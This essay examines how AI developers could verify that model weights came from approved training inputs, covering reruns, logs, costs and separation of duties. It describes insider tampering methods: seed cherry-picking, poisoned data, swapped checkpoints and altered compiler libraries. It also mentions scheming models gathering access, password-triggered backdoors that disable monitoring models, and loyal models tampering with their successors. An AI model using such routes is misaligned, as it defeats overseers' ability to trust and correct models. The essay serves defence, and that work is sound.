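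Inference-verification methods are for the second case, in which results differ slightly even without tampering. Their developers designed them mostly for customers who pay for one model and suspect that the provider is running a cheaper one. In TOPLOC, the machine generating the text saves a compact fingerprint of some of the largest values inside the model as it runs. The checker runs the stated model over the same text and tests whether its values are close enough to the fingerprint. Different weights or a different prompt should produce noticeably different values.

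DiFR includes a method that uses the random seed, so the text itself becomes evidence. SGLang's way of choosing words shows why this works. For each candidate word, the software adds a random number, computed from the seed, to the model's score. It then picks the word with the highest total. Suppose the model is choosing between two suppliers:

| | Model's score | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
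| Acme | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Bolt | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

An unedited rollout should contain Bolt. If the recorded rollout contains Acme instead, rounding is unlikely to explain it, because it would have to shift a total by 0.4. If the two totals had been 2.1000 and 2.0999, rounding could easily have reversed them, and the checker should ignore the mismatch. Without the seed, the checker would know only that the model sometimes outputs Acme, which is consistent with both an unedited rollout and an edited one.

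A checker who rejected every mismatched token would be overwhelmed by false alarms. In one of Gond and colleagues' workloads, based on long scientific papers, ordinary generation differed from the fixed-size check 3,351 times across 4,096 honest requests, or about once every 240 tokens. A set of everyday conversations produced 96 mismatches, or about one every 8,800 tokens. The normal rate therefore depends heavily on the task, and a threshold set on short conversations would produce many false alarms on long documents.

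The tolerance lets an insider choose either of two nearly tied words without raising suspicion. An insider who wanted the model to favour Acme could look for near-ties in a million rollouts and settle them all in Acme's favour. It is an open experimental question whether that would be enough to instil a preference, but the checker could at least test whether near-ties go one way more often than expected by chance.

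An insider who can choose the seed has a bigger opportunity to tamper, because they can generate a hundred genuine rollouts for each prompt and keep the one that recommends Acme. That rollout would pass every test described here. The software should therefore compute each rollout's seed from the run's main seed and the rollout's position in the schedule. The record also has to account for every position, because an insider could get a similar effect by deleting unwelcome rollouts and blaming a time limit.

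None of these methods can confirm what a live tool returned. Even if the checkpoint generated all the text attributed to it, it may have been responding to a web page that an insider made up. The company would need a separate, tamper-evident log of traffic between the model and its tools, kept by a team that doesn't run the training.

### Telling a fault from tampering

Even when the software is perfectly deterministic, processors occasionally produce wrong results without signalling an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a pre-training run of 100,000 steps would have 100 to 1,000 of these silent faults. At the same rate, a post-training run with a hundredth as much computing might have one to ten. Rounding would remove some of the errors, but one that survives is enough to change the final hash. A repeat run would have its own faults in different places.

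If a second team's weights first differ from the original at step 700, the company can repeat that step on two more machines, starting from the last checkpoint where the weights matched.

- If the two new results differ from each other, the process probably isn't repeatable, and the mismatch is no evidence of tampering.
- If both match the original, the second team's run probably had a fault.
- If they match each other and the second team's result, something went wrong in the original run.

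The last outcome is difficult to interpret because either a silent fault or an insider's extra training example would produce it. Repeating the step on the original machine can help, since a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same error again, while a one-off fault will not recur.

The difference between the two sets of weights is another clue. A flipped bit in a stored weight changes just one number at first, while an extra training example changes nearly all the weights being trained. But a fault early in a step can also spread to most of the weights before the step ends. Comparing every operation within the step would distinguish the two causes, but companies rarely keep those intermediate results, and a rerun won't recreate a one-time fault. Investigators would then have to look at who had access to the machine and whether the logs are consistent with one another.

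The company can correct the weights without knowing what caused the mismatch. If the second team follows a few steps behind the original run, both teams can stop at the first mismatch, return to the last checkpoint on which they agreed, and continue from the result that most machines reproduce. They lose a few minutes of work, and the corrected weights come from the approved inputs whether the cause was a fault or an insider. If the company waits until the end to compare, it has to discard everything after step 700 and either use the second team's weights or train again.

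Frequent false alarms would still weaken the check, because people stop investigating alarms that are almost always harmless. Suppose a company does 500 post-training runs a year, and an insider tampers with one of them every ten years. If 5 per cent of honest runs fail to match, the company gets about 250 false alarms for each real one. Engineers facing a release date would soon start to approve mismatched runs and blame the hardware. If only 0.1 per cent of honest runs fail to match, there are about five false alarms for each real one, and the company could investigate every alarm.

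A check that often raises false alarms also makes it easier for an insider to hide tampering. They could tamper with a run on a machine known for faults, or cause harmless mismatches for months until their colleagues stop paying attention. Still, an exact comparison is safer than one that tolerates small differences. The company can record every mismatch and look for patterns across runs. Mismatches caused by hardware faults should cluster on particular machines, while those caused by tampering are more likely to involve the same people, accounts or datasets across different machines.

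## What rebuilding a frontier checkpoint would cost

A company that can repeat its post-training exactly still has to decide how much of it to repeat. A rebuild takes computing time and storage and may delay a release. It also works only while the company keeps the old machines and software usable.

Computing time is usually the biggest item, and a simple formula gives a first estimate:

rerun compute = original compute × share rerun × slowdown from determinism

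Suppose a training run would take a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) with ordinary software. If a second team repeats half of it with deterministic software that takes 1.3 times as long, the rerun needs 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 650,000 GPU-hours. The original run has to use the deterministic software too, which adds 300,000 GPU-hours and brings the total for the check to 950,000. A company that already trains deterministically to make debugging easier would use those 300,000 GPU-hours anyway.

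The slowdown can easily account for most of the added computation. Published slowdowns range from 2 per cent, for a rerun on an identical arrangement of GPUs, to more than fivefold, for software that produces bit-identical results on different makes of processor. Checking the whole million-hour run would add 1.04 million GPU-hours with a 2 per cent slowdown and 9 million with a fivefold one, because both the original run and the rerun would be slowed.

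### What developers have disclosed

Developers of closed frontier models don't publish what it costs to post-train them, so the best figures come from open models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1, a reasoning model, took 512 GPUs about 80 hours. DeepSeek used more than twice as much computing to train R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, and a small amount to create fine-tuning data. Together these cost $294,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Training DeepSeek-V3, whose base model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make R1, cost $5.576 million at market rates, so this post-training added only about 5 per cent to that cost.

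The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has disclosed more about Olmo 3, a family of models that it released with all the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The institute then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

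| Model or company | What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1's own training | 41,000 GPU-hours, $82,000 | Hours disclosed, price assumed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same plus R1-Zero and data creation | 147,000 GPU-hours, $294,000 | Hours disclosed, price assumed |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Nine days of post-training | At most 221,000 GPU-hours, $442,000 | Calculated from disclosed days and cluster size |
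| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 21 more days of reinforcement learning | 113,000 GPU-hours, $226,000 | Calculated from disclosed days and GPUs |
| OpenAI, 2024 | All final training runs, including pre-training | About $500 million | Outside estimate |

The $2 price for an H100-hour is a convention. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one cloud service charged $2.49 in April 2026. At that rate, Olmo's cost would rise from $2.75 million to $3.4 million.

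R1's 5 per cent is probably a poor guide to current models, because reinforcement learning has grown. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, the reinforcement learning stage with automatically checked answers took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training took 327 in total.

A rebuild can cost much less than the original project because it skips the failures. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, but a rebuild would repeat only one, which takes 9,200 GPU-hours and costs $18,000. The Cantonese project spent another 775 GPU-hours on failed reinforcement learning attempts, which a rebuild would also skip. However, some checkpoints merge several runs, and a rebuild has to repeat them all.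 Olmo's developers, for example, ran one late phase of pre-training twice in parallel and merged the results.

Replaying recorded rollouts would save more. In the main reinforcement learning stage of the Cantonese project, generating text took 81 per cent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. A second team that repeated only the weight updates would need roughly a fifth to an eighth of the original time. Much of the generation time was spent waiting for a few very long answers to finish, which a replay would avoid. However, replay gives weaker assurance, because an edited rollout would pass the check.

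### Estimates for the leading companies

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The two Chinese companies disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The other figures are estimates, including OpenAI's bill of about $5 billion for 2024, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

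If those shares are about right, repeating every final run once, including pre-training, would raise OpenAI's research computing bill by a tenth, assuming no slowdown. With deterministic software that takes 20 per cent longer, the increase would be about 13 per cent. With a fivefold slowdown it would be 86 per cent, which seems much harder to justify.

Estimating the reinforcement learning of one closed model is harder. Denain and Wu convert arithmetic operations into dollars like this:

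cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that a run achieves. They assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text, their article gives 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. At $2.49 per GPU-hour, 10²⁴ operations on H800s cost about $2.8 million at 25 per cent utilisation and $70 million at 1 per cent. An outsider who knew exactly how many operations a company had run could therefore still misjudge the cost by a factor of ten or more.

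Suppose a frontier company post-trains a model on 50,000 GPUs for 30 days. Repeating the run would take 36 million GPU-hours, which would cost $90 million at the April rental price. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's article, estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the capacity for about 1.7 million chips. The repeat run would use about 3 per cent of that capacity for a month.

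### How much to store

A checkpoint that can restart training is much bigger than the model. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, it commonly takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 4 for each of two running averages. At that size, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 terabytes.

| What the company keeps | Storage |
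|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint | 14 terabytes |
| 100 checkpoints | 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) |
| 10,000 checkpoints | 140 petabytes |
| 1 hash | 32 bytes |
| 10,000 hashes | 320 kilobytes |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month (an assumed round number), 100 checkpoints cost $28,000 a month. Storing a checkpoint for every step of a 10,000-step run costs $2.8 million a month, and Banerjee and Aarne expect such step-by-step snapshots to be a bottleneck. Checkpoint size also depends on the optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* used the Muon optimizer for most of its weights. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, so on the same assumptions a checkpoint of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes about 16 terabytes instead of 22.

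Few companies would need to save a checkpoint at every step. If they follow OPEN-1B in saving a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, investigators can find the exact step at which a rerun diverges by repeating at most 100 steps.

Hashing 14 terabytes at every step would take many servers, though. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured when they signed Llama 3.1 405B, one server would need more than three hours per step. A 30-day run of 10,000 steps completes a step about every four minutes, so around 45 such servers would have to share the hashing to keep up.

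### Rerunning segments side by side

Stored checkpoints can shorten the wait for a result because different machines can rerun different segments at the same time. Suppose a 30-day run left 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. Ignoring the slowdown from determinism, a second team could rerun it from the beginning in 30 days, give ten groups of machines ten segments each and finish in three days, or give 100 groups one segment each and finish in 7.2 hours. All three options use the same number of GPU-hours.

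Each group needs a cluster that matches the original, or it will work more slowly. For the hypothetical run on 50,000 GPUs, ten groups would need 500,000 GPUs, which is a lot to take away from paying customers, even for three days.

Separate reruns are as good as one continuous rerun only if the first segment starts from the approved parent checkpoint, each segment's rerun ends with the same hash as the next segment's starting checkpoint, and the last rerun produces the approved weights. If no one compares the end of segment 56 with the start of segment 57, an insider could have swapped the checkpoint there, and both segments would still look correct when checked separately.

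Suppose segment 57 fails and the other 99 match. The later checkpoints all build on altered weights, so the company has to train again from the start of segment 57. It can find the tampering quickly by rerunning segments side by side, but it has to retrain them one after another, which takes about 13 days.

In reinforcement learning, a segment can end while the model is halfway through thousands of answers, so the checkpoint has to include the unfinished ones. DeepSeek already saves them so that they can resume after a machine fails. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log that stores every token as the model generates it. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would favour short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and would train the model to write less. DeepSeek also logs every command that a model runs in its test environments, and its result, and can replay a session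 from that log. A company with such logs has already built much of the recording system that a rerun needs, but it would have to keep the logs after training ends and protect them from editing.

### Where a rebuild has to begin

The cheapest rebuild repeats only the last stage of post-training, starting from the existing parent checkpoint without checking it. Banerjee argues that the end of training is the best time to attack, so this rebuild is a sensible place to start. It can't expose anything an insider did earlier.

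Rebuilding all of post-training is a very large job for some models. The final version of DeepSeek's V4 learned from more than ten specialist models, or teachers, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. Suppose there are ten teachers and each takes as much computing as the final imitation stage. Rebuilding only the last stage then takes one unit of computing, while rebuilding all of post-training takes eleven. The teachers don't depend on one another, so a team with enough GPUs could rebuild all ten at once and finish in two units of time instead of eleven.

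The company could instead accept the teachers as approved inputs and keep their weights. At 16 bits per weight, a teacher as big as V4's larger model takes 3.2 terabytes. Storing the teachers' outputs would take far more space, because the student learns from the probability that a teacher gives to every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. At two bytes each, the probabilities for 10 billion tokens of training text would take at least 2 petabytes. A rerun should therefore load the teachers and calculate the probabilities again.

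*DeepSeek-V4* also describes using the model in training as the grader for tasks without an easily checked answer. Reinforcement learning improves its answering and its grading together, so the company can't approve one fixed grader file before the run. To regenerate the scores, a second team has to reproduce the model at every step.

Rebuilding the base checkpoint means repeating pre-training, and DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each parameter in use. The model has 49 billion in use, so pre-training would take about 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour and with Denain and Wu's range for utilisation, one repetition would cost roughly $16 million to $36 million before any slowdown. The estimate is rough because V4's attention layers and number formats differ from those the rule is based on.

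The second team would also have to reproduce the interruptions. When the model's error suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily switched to a mode that chose experts for each token using an older copy of the weights. A rebuild can skip the abandoned steps, but it has to switch modes at the same points and use the same older weights. Otherwise the hashes will differ even without tampering.

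A company might not have to pay to rebuild a base model for every release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Such a developer could rebuild the base once, confirm its hash, and rely on that result for every model built on it. The expense would be worthwhile because tampering in a shared base could affect all of those models.

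### Keeping old machines and software usable

Software is the cheaper part to preserve. The company has to archive the training code, libraries, compilers and drivers, which take up little space compared with the checkpoints, and make sure they still run. An archive left unopened for two years may depend on a licence server or a download that no longer exists. Rerunning one old segment of training every few months would find such problems while the people who wrote the software still remember it. In a run with 100 segments, each test would use about 1 per cent of the original computing.

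Hardware is a harder problem, because the kind of determinism that slows training least works only on the same type of GPU in the same arrangement. Setting aside 64 GPUs for three years would cost $3.4 million at $2 an hour, more than the cost of the 56 days of training that produced Olmo 3 Think. The real cost is lower because the company can use the GPUs for other work in the meantime, but it still has to replace broken ones with the same model, which the manufacturer may have stopped making. Software that gives the same bits on any processor avoids this problem but slows training from the start.

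Privacy law can also make a run impossible to repeat exactly, by requiring the company to delete some of the customer conversations it used in post-training. The company would have to finish the rebuild before deleting them, or keep such data out of any run it may need to repeat.

These problems are all reasons to rebuild early. Once a complete rerun has matched, the company can delete most of the intermediate checkpoints and no longer needs the old GPUs, at least for checking how the weights were made. If it waits until it has a reason to be suspicious, it has to keep everything in the meantime.

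### Paying now or paying later

The table shows the cost of four policies for the hypothetical run on 50,000 GPUs. The figures are based on three assumptions: the final stage takes six of the 30 days, training takes 20 per cent longer with deterministic software, and the second team has as many GPUs as the first. The costs include the slowdown of the original run but not storage.

| Policy | Extra computing | Wait after training | Main weakness |
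|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild all post-training afterwards | $125 million | 36 days | The delay |
| Second run alongside the first | $125 million or more | Hours | Needs 100,000 GPUs at once |
| Rebuild the final stage only | $25 million | 7 days | Misses earlier tampering |
| Rebuild only on suspicion | $18 million at first | None | Someone has to become suspicious |

Running the rebuild alongside the original looks best if the company has the GPUs, because it also catches a divergence while it is still easy to repair. But a second team working in parallel can't skip the runs that fail. When the Olmo team tried four learning rates, nobody knew in advance which would work best, so a second team would have had to copy all four runs. It could instead wait and repeat only the chosen run. Waiting adds a day or two for a short stage such as fine-tuning, but for a month of reinforcement learning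 it brings back most of the delay that a parallel run is meant to avoid.

Rebuilding a checkpoint only when someone suspects tampering is the cheapest policy and probably the one most companies would choose. It works better against sabotage than against a secret loyalty, which is designed to avoid raising suspicion. The model would also be in use while investigators waited for old machines to become free.

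A company could improve on this by rebuilding some releases in full, chosen at random. If it picked one release in five after training had finished, it would pay about a fifth of the cost of rebuilding them all, and an insider who made an unrecorded change would face a one-in-five chance of discovery, however small the change. Checking a fifth of the segments in every release gives the same odds of catching a change to one segment, but a full rebuild establishes the whole history of at least some models.

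### Whether anyone should have to do this

Hatta's last requirement for reproducible AI is that it be affordable, because organisations will ignore rules they can't afford to follow. He would therefore begin with small, specialised models, use cheaper ways to achieve determinism, and let outsiders rebuild only parts of a large run. He wouldn't require most organisations to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full at 2026 prices. He takes seriously the objection that expensive rules could entrench the biggest companies, and would make the obligations grow with model size.

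Hatta's conclusion is convincing for the volunteers and public bodies he has in mind, but a frontier developer owns the data and has already obtained the GPUs once. It can also start by rebuilding only post-training. At R1's reported prices, repeating the last steps would have cost less than one engineer's salary. However, a partial rebuild is a weaker substitute for a full one inside a company than it is for Hatta's outsiders, because an insider may need to alter only one step, which a partial rebuild could miss.

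Banerjee and Aarne compare the cost with the damage a compromised model could do. Intelligence analysts might rely on a system that underestimates an adversary, and a military drone might ignore targets that display a certain mark. In their main scenario, set in 2028, a subverted coding assistant puts subtle flaws into American software for nine months before anyone notices. Companies and government agencies then have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell which code is safe.

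That scenario is a better argument for inspecting data than for paying for rebuilds. The attackers plant poisoned code in public repositories and the developer collects it, so an exact rerun would reproduce the subverted model. The stakes are a reason to rebuild only when the tampering would make the rebuilt model differ from the original, for example because an insider added the same poisoned code to a run without recording it.

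If such an attack would do $100 billion of damage, a $125 million rebuild would be worth its price when more than one release in 800 contained tampering that a rerun would expose. Nobody has the evidence to say whether the true rate is higher. The developer would pay for the GPUs and lose the 36 days, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on customers and the public. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will get defences of this kind funded, and they warn that security measures which slow engineers down tend not to get adopted.

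## Who approves the inputs and who controls the checks

A company that pays for a rebuild still has to decide who acts on the result. Suppose a second team's rerun finishes on a Friday with the wrong hash, and the company plans to release the model on Monday. If the release manager blames a faulty processor and goes ahead, the rerun has detected the mismatch without protecting anyone.

Reruns, logs, attestation and proofs all depend on people to do four jobs, and an insider who holds one of those jobs may be able to tamper with a model without breaking the mathematics behind these checks.

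| Job | What a dishonest holder can do |
|---|---|
| Approving inputs | Add a poisoned dataset to the approved list, so that every later check passes |
| Holding the signing keys | Sign a swapped checkpoint or a false log entry |
| Running the verifier | Report a match that never happened |
| Acting on a mismatch | Call it a hardware fault and release the model |

### Which checks still bind which insider

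An engineer who prepares data or writes training code faces the most checks. Reruns and lineage records make it hard for her to add an unlisted file or swap a checkpoint, so stopping her depends mainly on the people who review her data. The threat of prosecution may not deter her much. Banerjee and Aarne expect that prosecutors would often have to rely on American computer-fraud law, and as far as they know, no court has applied it to employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

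An infrastructure administrator may have no say over what a dataset contains, but he runs the machines that store the data, build the software and schedule the jobs. If he administers both teams' storage, he can give them the same altered file. He can't easily get around a rerun on machines somebody else administers, or a log if outside witnesses have saved its past roots. Attestation also restricts him, unless he can open the server and attach a probe.

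Executives can tamper with a model without handling any files themselves. They can tell a subordinate to approve a dataset, move an uncooperative reviewer to another project or cut the budget for reruns. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives may influence internal reviews, and cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of concentrated power without accountability. A model trained under an executive's orders can pass every technical check, because the company did approve the inputs and those inputs produced the weights.

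Only people outside an executive's authority, or willing to defy it, can stop this. A board member might hold one of the signing keys, or an employee might report the tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check one another's AI development, describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. It adds that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. An executive who needs help from an engineer, a data reviewer and a release manager has to trust all three to keep quiet, but may not have to trust anyone if AI agents can do the work.

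AI agents already do some of this work. Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, warns that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could gather more and more access unnoticed while automating research. Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model has separate sections on code backdoors that would help future misaligned models and on poisoning those models' training data.

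A company can keep signing keys away from an agent and log every instruction it receives. The bigger danger is that the company also uses agents as reviewers. If one model writes the data loader, reviews it and investigates the mismatch, it effectively holds several of the four jobs. In his note for Forethought, Davidson describes an insider who has trained a model to drop its safeguards when given a password. The insider could use the same password to take over the monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack. Using another developer's model as the reviewer would make this harder.

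| Insider | Checks that still bind | Likeliest way round them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Second-team reruns, lineage records, attestation | Getting poisoned data approved |
| Infrastructure administrator | Reruns on other people's machines, outside witnesses, attestation | Altering a file that both teams load |
| Executive | Keys held outside the company, external reruns, whistleblowers | Ordering staff to approve an input or ignore a mismatch |
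| AI agent | Keys held by people, attestation, review by an unrelated model | Writing code and also reviewing it |

### Dividing the jobs

In a well-run bank, the clerk who requests a large payment can't also approve it. Auditors call this separation of duties. In model training, it would mean that nobody approves data they submitted and the approvers can't edit the log. The people who run the verifier would also report to someone other than the head of training.

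Multi-party approval requires a minimum number of signatures. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 2 per cent chance of helping an attacker, willingly or not. If any one of them can approve a release, the chance that the attacker can get one approved is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. If a release needs three signatures, the attacker needs help from at least three of the five people, and the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000.

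That calculation assumes the five act independently. If they all report to one executive, a single order may produce three signatures. A single piece of malware may do the same if one administrator manages all their laptops. Signatures also add little if nobody reads the data before signing.

In an older post on the security of frontier models, Anthropic recommends a related rule, under which nobody has permanent access to critical production systems and anyone who needs access has to ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time. Anthropic wants companies to apply this rule to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model.

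Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different teams different parts of the data filter, so that no single insider understands all of it. They concede that this slows people down and may produce worse filters. It also gives more power to the few people who know the whole system.

A company should also not let the release manager decide what to do about a mismatch. The deployment system could block any checkpoint that a rerun failed to reproduce, unless several people outside the release team sign an override. If the override goes into a log that outside witnesses follow, an executive can still force a release but can't easily hide it later. Witnesses who expect an entry for every release would also notice if the company stopped adding entries.

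### Letting outsiders repeat the run

Having another organisation rerun the training is probably the strongest check on executives, because they can't reassign or dismiss its staff. It is also the check companies have most reason to refuse. The outsiders need the training code, the post-training data and the parent checkpoint, which are among the things a competitor would most like to steal. The data may also include customers' private conversations. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so an external rerun lowers the risk of tampering but raises the risk of theft.

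The outsiders could instead come to the data. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. For a company, the outside team could install its own verification software on such a cluster on site. Both sides would inspect the machines, and only the 32-byte hash of the resulting weights, which reveals nothing useful about the model, would leave the room.

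Baker and colleagues say that developers or governments still have to build these clusters. They also want tests that can spot data and code designed to fool a partial rerun. A small cluster could repeat only part of a frontier run in a reasonable time, so, like any spot check, it could miss tampering in the parts it didn't repeat.

Outside checkers would gain power too, since they could delay a competitor's release by reporting a mismatch. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. If a verification mechanism can also enforce rules, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

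Governments that run these checks have interests of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that US agencies have good reason to test models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but none to test for loyalty to the executive branch. It says that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to that branch. If a government laboratory reran the training, the check would have the same weakness, because an official who wanted a loyal model could influence the people checking it. Two outside teams that answer to different authorities would be harder to influence.

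### When both runs use the same compromised tool

Even two honest teams can agree on a wrong result if they share a tool that somebody has altered. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile a new version of it with an older one. An attacker can exploit this:

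1. Change the compiler's source code so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Add a second change, so that it inserts both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. Compile the altered source and install the result.
4. Restore the clean source.

Reviewers who read the compiler's source find nothing wrong, but anyone who recompiles it with the installed compiler gets the backdoor again. Two teams that rebuild the compiler this way can get identical files that both contain the backdoor.

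In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which he later demonstrated on the widely used GCC compiler. It requires a second compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have altered in the same way. Here, A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its bits differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way, but it should do what S specifies.
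2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

If A is an untampered compiler that compiled itself from S, then A and X follow the same instructions, so they translate S into the same bits and Y is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, Y will lack the backdoor and the files will differ. The compilers have to be deterministic, and T has to be free of flaws that affect this test, though it can have others.

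Similarly, in training, an insider could alter the compiled library that both teams use to multiply matrices so that it pushes the weights slightly in one direction. The approved source code would look clean, and the teams' hashes would match because both loaded the altered library. Building the library from source would protect each team from this attack, but not from one that came from a shared compiler.

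The company can use Wheeler's method to check the compiler, then have both teams build the libraries with it and compare the files. This doesn't cover the chip manufacturer's firmware or any other software whose source code the company doesn't have. It also doesn't detect malicious lines in the approved source.

For more independence, two teams could write their training software separately and compare the final weights. The weights would match bit for bit only if both programs followed a specification that fixed the source of random numbers, every rounding rule, the order of every sum (which affects the result because of rounding), and the method for approximating functions such as exponentials. The usual standard for computer arithmetic determines the exact result of an addition, but doesn't require one for exponentials.

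Parts of this look feasible, because Rhyner and colleagues matched training steps across two makes of GPU, and Badash and colleagues matched one type of operation across different processors. It would be much harder to get bit-identical results from two separately written systems that post-train a large model, and nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

A more practical test would use the second program to recompute randomly chosen operations from the main run. This would quickly expose a library that altered every multiplication, but would probably miss one that tampered with only a single step.

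A problem much like Thompson's arises when a model helps train its successor. Davidson worries that a secretly loyal model could tamper with development so that future models share its loyalty. It could do this through the code and data it produces, even if the company removed the original poisoned examples. Following Wheeler, the company could give the same work to an unrelated model. But the two models wouldn't write identical data, so the company could compare only how the resulting successors behave.

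### What Anthropic says it does

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Anthropic, one of the twelve, has published unusually specific goals, but many of them describe plans.

Anthropic's emphasis has changed quickly. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stated that the aims were to prevent misuse and theft of the weights. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy that took effect in February 2026 also requires protection against insiders, and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, up to and including chief executives. He objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He also notes that only some risk reports need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The chief executive and the company's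 Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the others themselves.

The table separates the goals that Anthropic (2026) has set in its roadmap and related documents from what it reports having done.

| Measure | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of critical AI development | Target of 1 January 2027 | Goal |
| Hardening against attacks on weights and training | Target of 1 July 2027 | Goal |
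| Tying outputs to specific weights | A working prototype on production systems | Company's own report |
| Routine checks of sampled post-training data | Tried, then dropped; a recent repeat also found nothing | Company's own report |
| Confidential computing throughout model development | A possible feasibility study; Anthropic chose two other projects | No commitment |
| Signed checkpoints and reruns of training | Not among the roadmap's public goals | Unknown |

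Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap for security reasons, so it may sign checkpoints or repeat training runs without saying so publicly. It shares the full version with the board, the trust and every full-time employee, so a dishonest employee can read what the company hides from other attackers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier AI agents after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. It adds that the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An insider who did so deliberately would be harder to stop.

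Anthropic's disclosures show that written controls can fail in practice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks.

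The reported offence was unauthorised use of the models, not altering training data. But it happened on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback, a common source of post-training data, and Anthropic admitted that its earlier risk report hadn't considered those platforms. A company that overlooks them in its risk assessment could easily omit them from its lineage records too.

Anthropic's documents don't show what the other eleven companies on METR's list do. Nvidia's signatures cover only the models it publishes, and DeepSeek, which isn't on the list, presents its deterministic training mainly as a debugging aid. It's unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind reruns any post-training to catch insiders.

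### What outside auditors will be able to see

So far, outside reviewers have mostly read companies' materials rather than repeated their work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, and METR assessed the evidence and reasoning. Such a review can find weak arguments, but reviewers who depend on the company's documents may never learn about a dataset the documents omit.

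In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who should fund the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Embedded evaluators could ask to see lineage records or watch a rerun, but Anthropic's roadmap doesn't promise that they will be allowed to do either.

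The voluntary White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An outside auditor or a board committee could help by holding a key that executives can't control. However, a company could have both without producing any evidence of how it made its weights.

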